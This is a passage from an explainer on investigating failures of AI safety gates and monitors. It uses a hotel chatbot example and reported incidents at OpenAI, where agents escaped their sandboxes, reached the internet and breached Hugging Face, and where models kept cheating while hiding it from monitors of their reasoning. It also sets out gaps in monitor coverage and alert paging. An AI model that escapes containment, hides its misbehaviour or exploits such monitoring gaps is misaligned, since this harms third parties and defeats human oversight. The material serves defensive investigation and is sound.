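Retraining a classifier fixes only one of these failures. If the classifier worked and the delivery software failed to apply the verdict, retraining would waste a lot of work.

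If the log fills in missing scores with zeros, a check that never ran can look like one that scored too low, so the investigator should read the status before the score. OpenAI's evaluations in July belong in the first row because the company had systems that monitored agents' reasoning for misbehaviour but was not running them on those evaluations. Between May and July, about 10% of the traffic from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, may also have escaped review because the monitor skipped one kind of event. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports this finding from a test by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

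Two of the failures can look alike, since in both the verdict is "block" and the user has the room number. Suppose the verdict came at token 60. If the last token released was token 60, the service stopped at the verdict, but the user already had the room number. If it was token 110, the service kept releasing tokens despite the verdict.

The hotel's record shows a problem with the merge rule. The personal-data classifier returned a logit of 3.0, a 95% chance that the answer disclosed personal data. A second classifier read the whole conversation and returned −2.0, apparently because a husband's question seemed innocent. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the merged score was

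0.55 × 3.0 + 0.45 × (−2.0) = 0.75,

and the gate blocked only at 1.0.

The investigator should keep looking, because one failure can hide another. If the merge rule had blocked the answer at token 60, the stranger would still have received the room number at token 40, since the hotel streamed its answers without holding anything back. The hotel has to change the merge rule and hold back the latest 30 tokens, the longest stretch its classifier can leave unchecked.

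Everything may also have worked as designed. If the hotel's policy never prohibited giving out room numbers, the remedy is a new policy.

### Replaying the traffic

An investigator should first replay the incident with the original configuration. If that replay doesn't reproduce the recorded scores, the investigator has no reason to trust a second replay with the proposed correction.

Classifiers that read only text are fairly easy to replay if the operator has kept the right versions. Replaying a probe also requires the original version of the protected model. If a company buys access to someone else's model, the supplier may have withdrawn that version.

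Most services also pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. If a model discloses a room number in one of every 20 attempts, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten new attempts will all be harmless. The investigator would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the disclosure at least once. The investigator should therefore test the gate on the recorded answer, and use new answers to estimate how often the model makes the mistake.

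Missing context can make a faulty gate look sound. Suppose the hotel has kept the question and answer but not the earlier message in which the user said he was the guest's husband. Without that message, the second classifier might return −0.5 instead of −2.0, which raises the merged score to 1.425. The replay would block the answer, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the gate had originally decided to block it too, but that the block was never carried out.

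An offline replay may also miss faults that depend on timing, because a check that timed out under heavy load may finish in time on an idle test server.

With agents, the recording is only valid up to the point where the new gate would have acted differently. OpenAI ran another safeguard, a model that reviews risky tool calls before they execute, on some of the recorded runs from July. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But the recordings don't show what the agents, which had been very persistent, would have tried after the first refusal. Similarly, if the original gate stopped an agent early, there is no recording of what the agent would have done under a looser setting.

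A developer can let the agent continue from a recorded point while another language model imitates its tools' responses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes this method and warns that inconsistencies in the imitation can reveal to the agent that its environment is artificial. The agent may then behave differently than in real use.

### OpenAI's replay of the July incident

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published the results of replaying the Hugging Face incident with its revised monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to intervene.

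This reconstruction is OpenAI's own, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. It is good evidence that monitoring those evaluations would have been worthwhile. It is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar incident, because OpenAI knew what the agents had done and, by August, had already used that knowledge to make its retrospective monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

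OpenAI's August timeline puts agents on the internet about 76 hours before the first disclosure at Hugging Face. The 30-hour figure from October is probably measured from a later escape, on 9 July. If so, agents had already been online for more than a day when the simulated alert came.

An alert also has to reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind a alert of the highest severity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. In August it said such alerts would page staff around the clock. By October, according to Diario TI, false alarms had led it to allow pages at any hour only for frontier training. Alerts on other traffic could page staff only during working hours, and pages for internal Codex traffic were off. Evaluations like the ones in July therefore seem to be left out of round-the-clock paging. Thirty hours is plenty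 of time to respond to an alert raised on a Tuesday morning, but one raised on a Friday evening might wait until Monday.

The replay covers agents that worked for days, so it provides little evidence about chat answers. A warning after half an hour can be useful when an attack takes days, but a chatbot can finish an answer in seconds.

An alert in September is better evidence that the system works, because the monitors raised it live. A model in a training run had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today reports that the team could investigate while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, while it strengthened containment.

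One success is weak evidence of the detection rate. A monitor that caught only one in 20 such escapes would have had a 5% chance of catching this one. Even ten catches out of ten would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To find out how many escapes went unnoticed, someone has to examine traffic that the monitors did not flag.

### Estimating what the gate missed

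OpenAI monitors traffic with a cascade in which probes screen the traffic and a language model reviews what they flag, along with a random 5% of what they pass. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

In an invented example, probes pass one million exchanges. The operator reviews a random 50,000 of them and finds three that the probes should have flagged. The estimated number of misses in the whole million is

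3 / 0.05 = 60.

The estimate is rough because it is based on a count of only three. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events, that count is compatible with a true average between about 0.62 and 8.77 per sample. Dividing both by 0.05 gives a 95% range of roughly 12 to 175 misses. If the reviewers had found none, the range would be zero to about 74, so a clean sample doesn't prove that the probes missed nothing.

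The operator can turn this into a miss rate by adding the harmful exchanges that the probes flagged. If the probes flagged 940, they missed about 60 of 1,000, or 6%, with a range from about 1% to 16%.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every miss. If it recognises only three-quarters of them, the best estimate rises from 60 to 80. A language model that reviews the sample may miss some of the same things as the probes, so people should check part of the sample too. They could hardly check all 50,000 exchanges, which would take about 1,670 hours at two minutes each.

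Random review is much better at measuring misses than at catching them. Any single missed exchange has a 5% chance of being selected. If an attacker sends 20 harmful requests and the probes miss them all, there is about a 64% chance that the sample includes at least one. The reviewer can then use the session ID to find the rest.

An operator can get more out of the same effort by reviewing a larger share of the exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 of the million exchanges fall into this group, and the operator reviews half of them along with 40,000 of the other 980,000. Two misses found in the first group would suggest four in that whole group, while one miss found in the second would suggest about 25 there. The operator still needs to sample the second group at random, because a probe may give an unfamiliar kind of harm a very low score.

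### Correcting the gate

The hotel could add an override that blocks any answer with a personal-data logit above 2.5. This would have blocked the answer on 1 May, but so would a rule that blocks every answer containing the word "room". The override also has to catch disclosures that its author hasn't seen, such as giving out a guest's home address or answering someone who claims to be her doctor. Then the hotel needs to run it on harmless traffic, where it would probably block answers to guests who ask for their own room number.

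A better solution is to give the chatbot access only to the booking of the person who has logged in. It can't disclose another guest's room number if it never receives it. The Decoder reports that METR wants incident investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether the planned fixes would reliably address the causes. For the hotel, addressing the cause means changing the chatbot's access to the booking system rather than adjusting the classifier.

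Past failures are useful as tests. OpenAI turned failures it had observed into adversarial evaluations and found that models that improved on them also behaved more safely in real use. That result concerns the models' own behaviour, but a gate's operator can build a similar set of tests from past failures. Some of the cases should stay hidden from whoever adjusts the gate, because otherwise the scores will mainly measure how well that person remembers the cases.

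Penalising a model for behaviour that a monitor flags can make later incidents harder to detect. OpenAI has observed models that continued to cheat but stopped revealing it in their written reasoning. When a training example triggers its misalignment monitors, the company therefore leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the example in training.

The hotel should run the new settings in shadow mode before letting them block anyone. After the switch, it can send harmless test requests to confirm that the correction is live, which is stronger evidence than an entry in a list of completed repairs. For example, in its notice about testing OpenAI's monitoring, METR originally stated that OpenAI had fixed all the vulnerabilities. METR corrected the notice on 29 October because one repair was still in progress.
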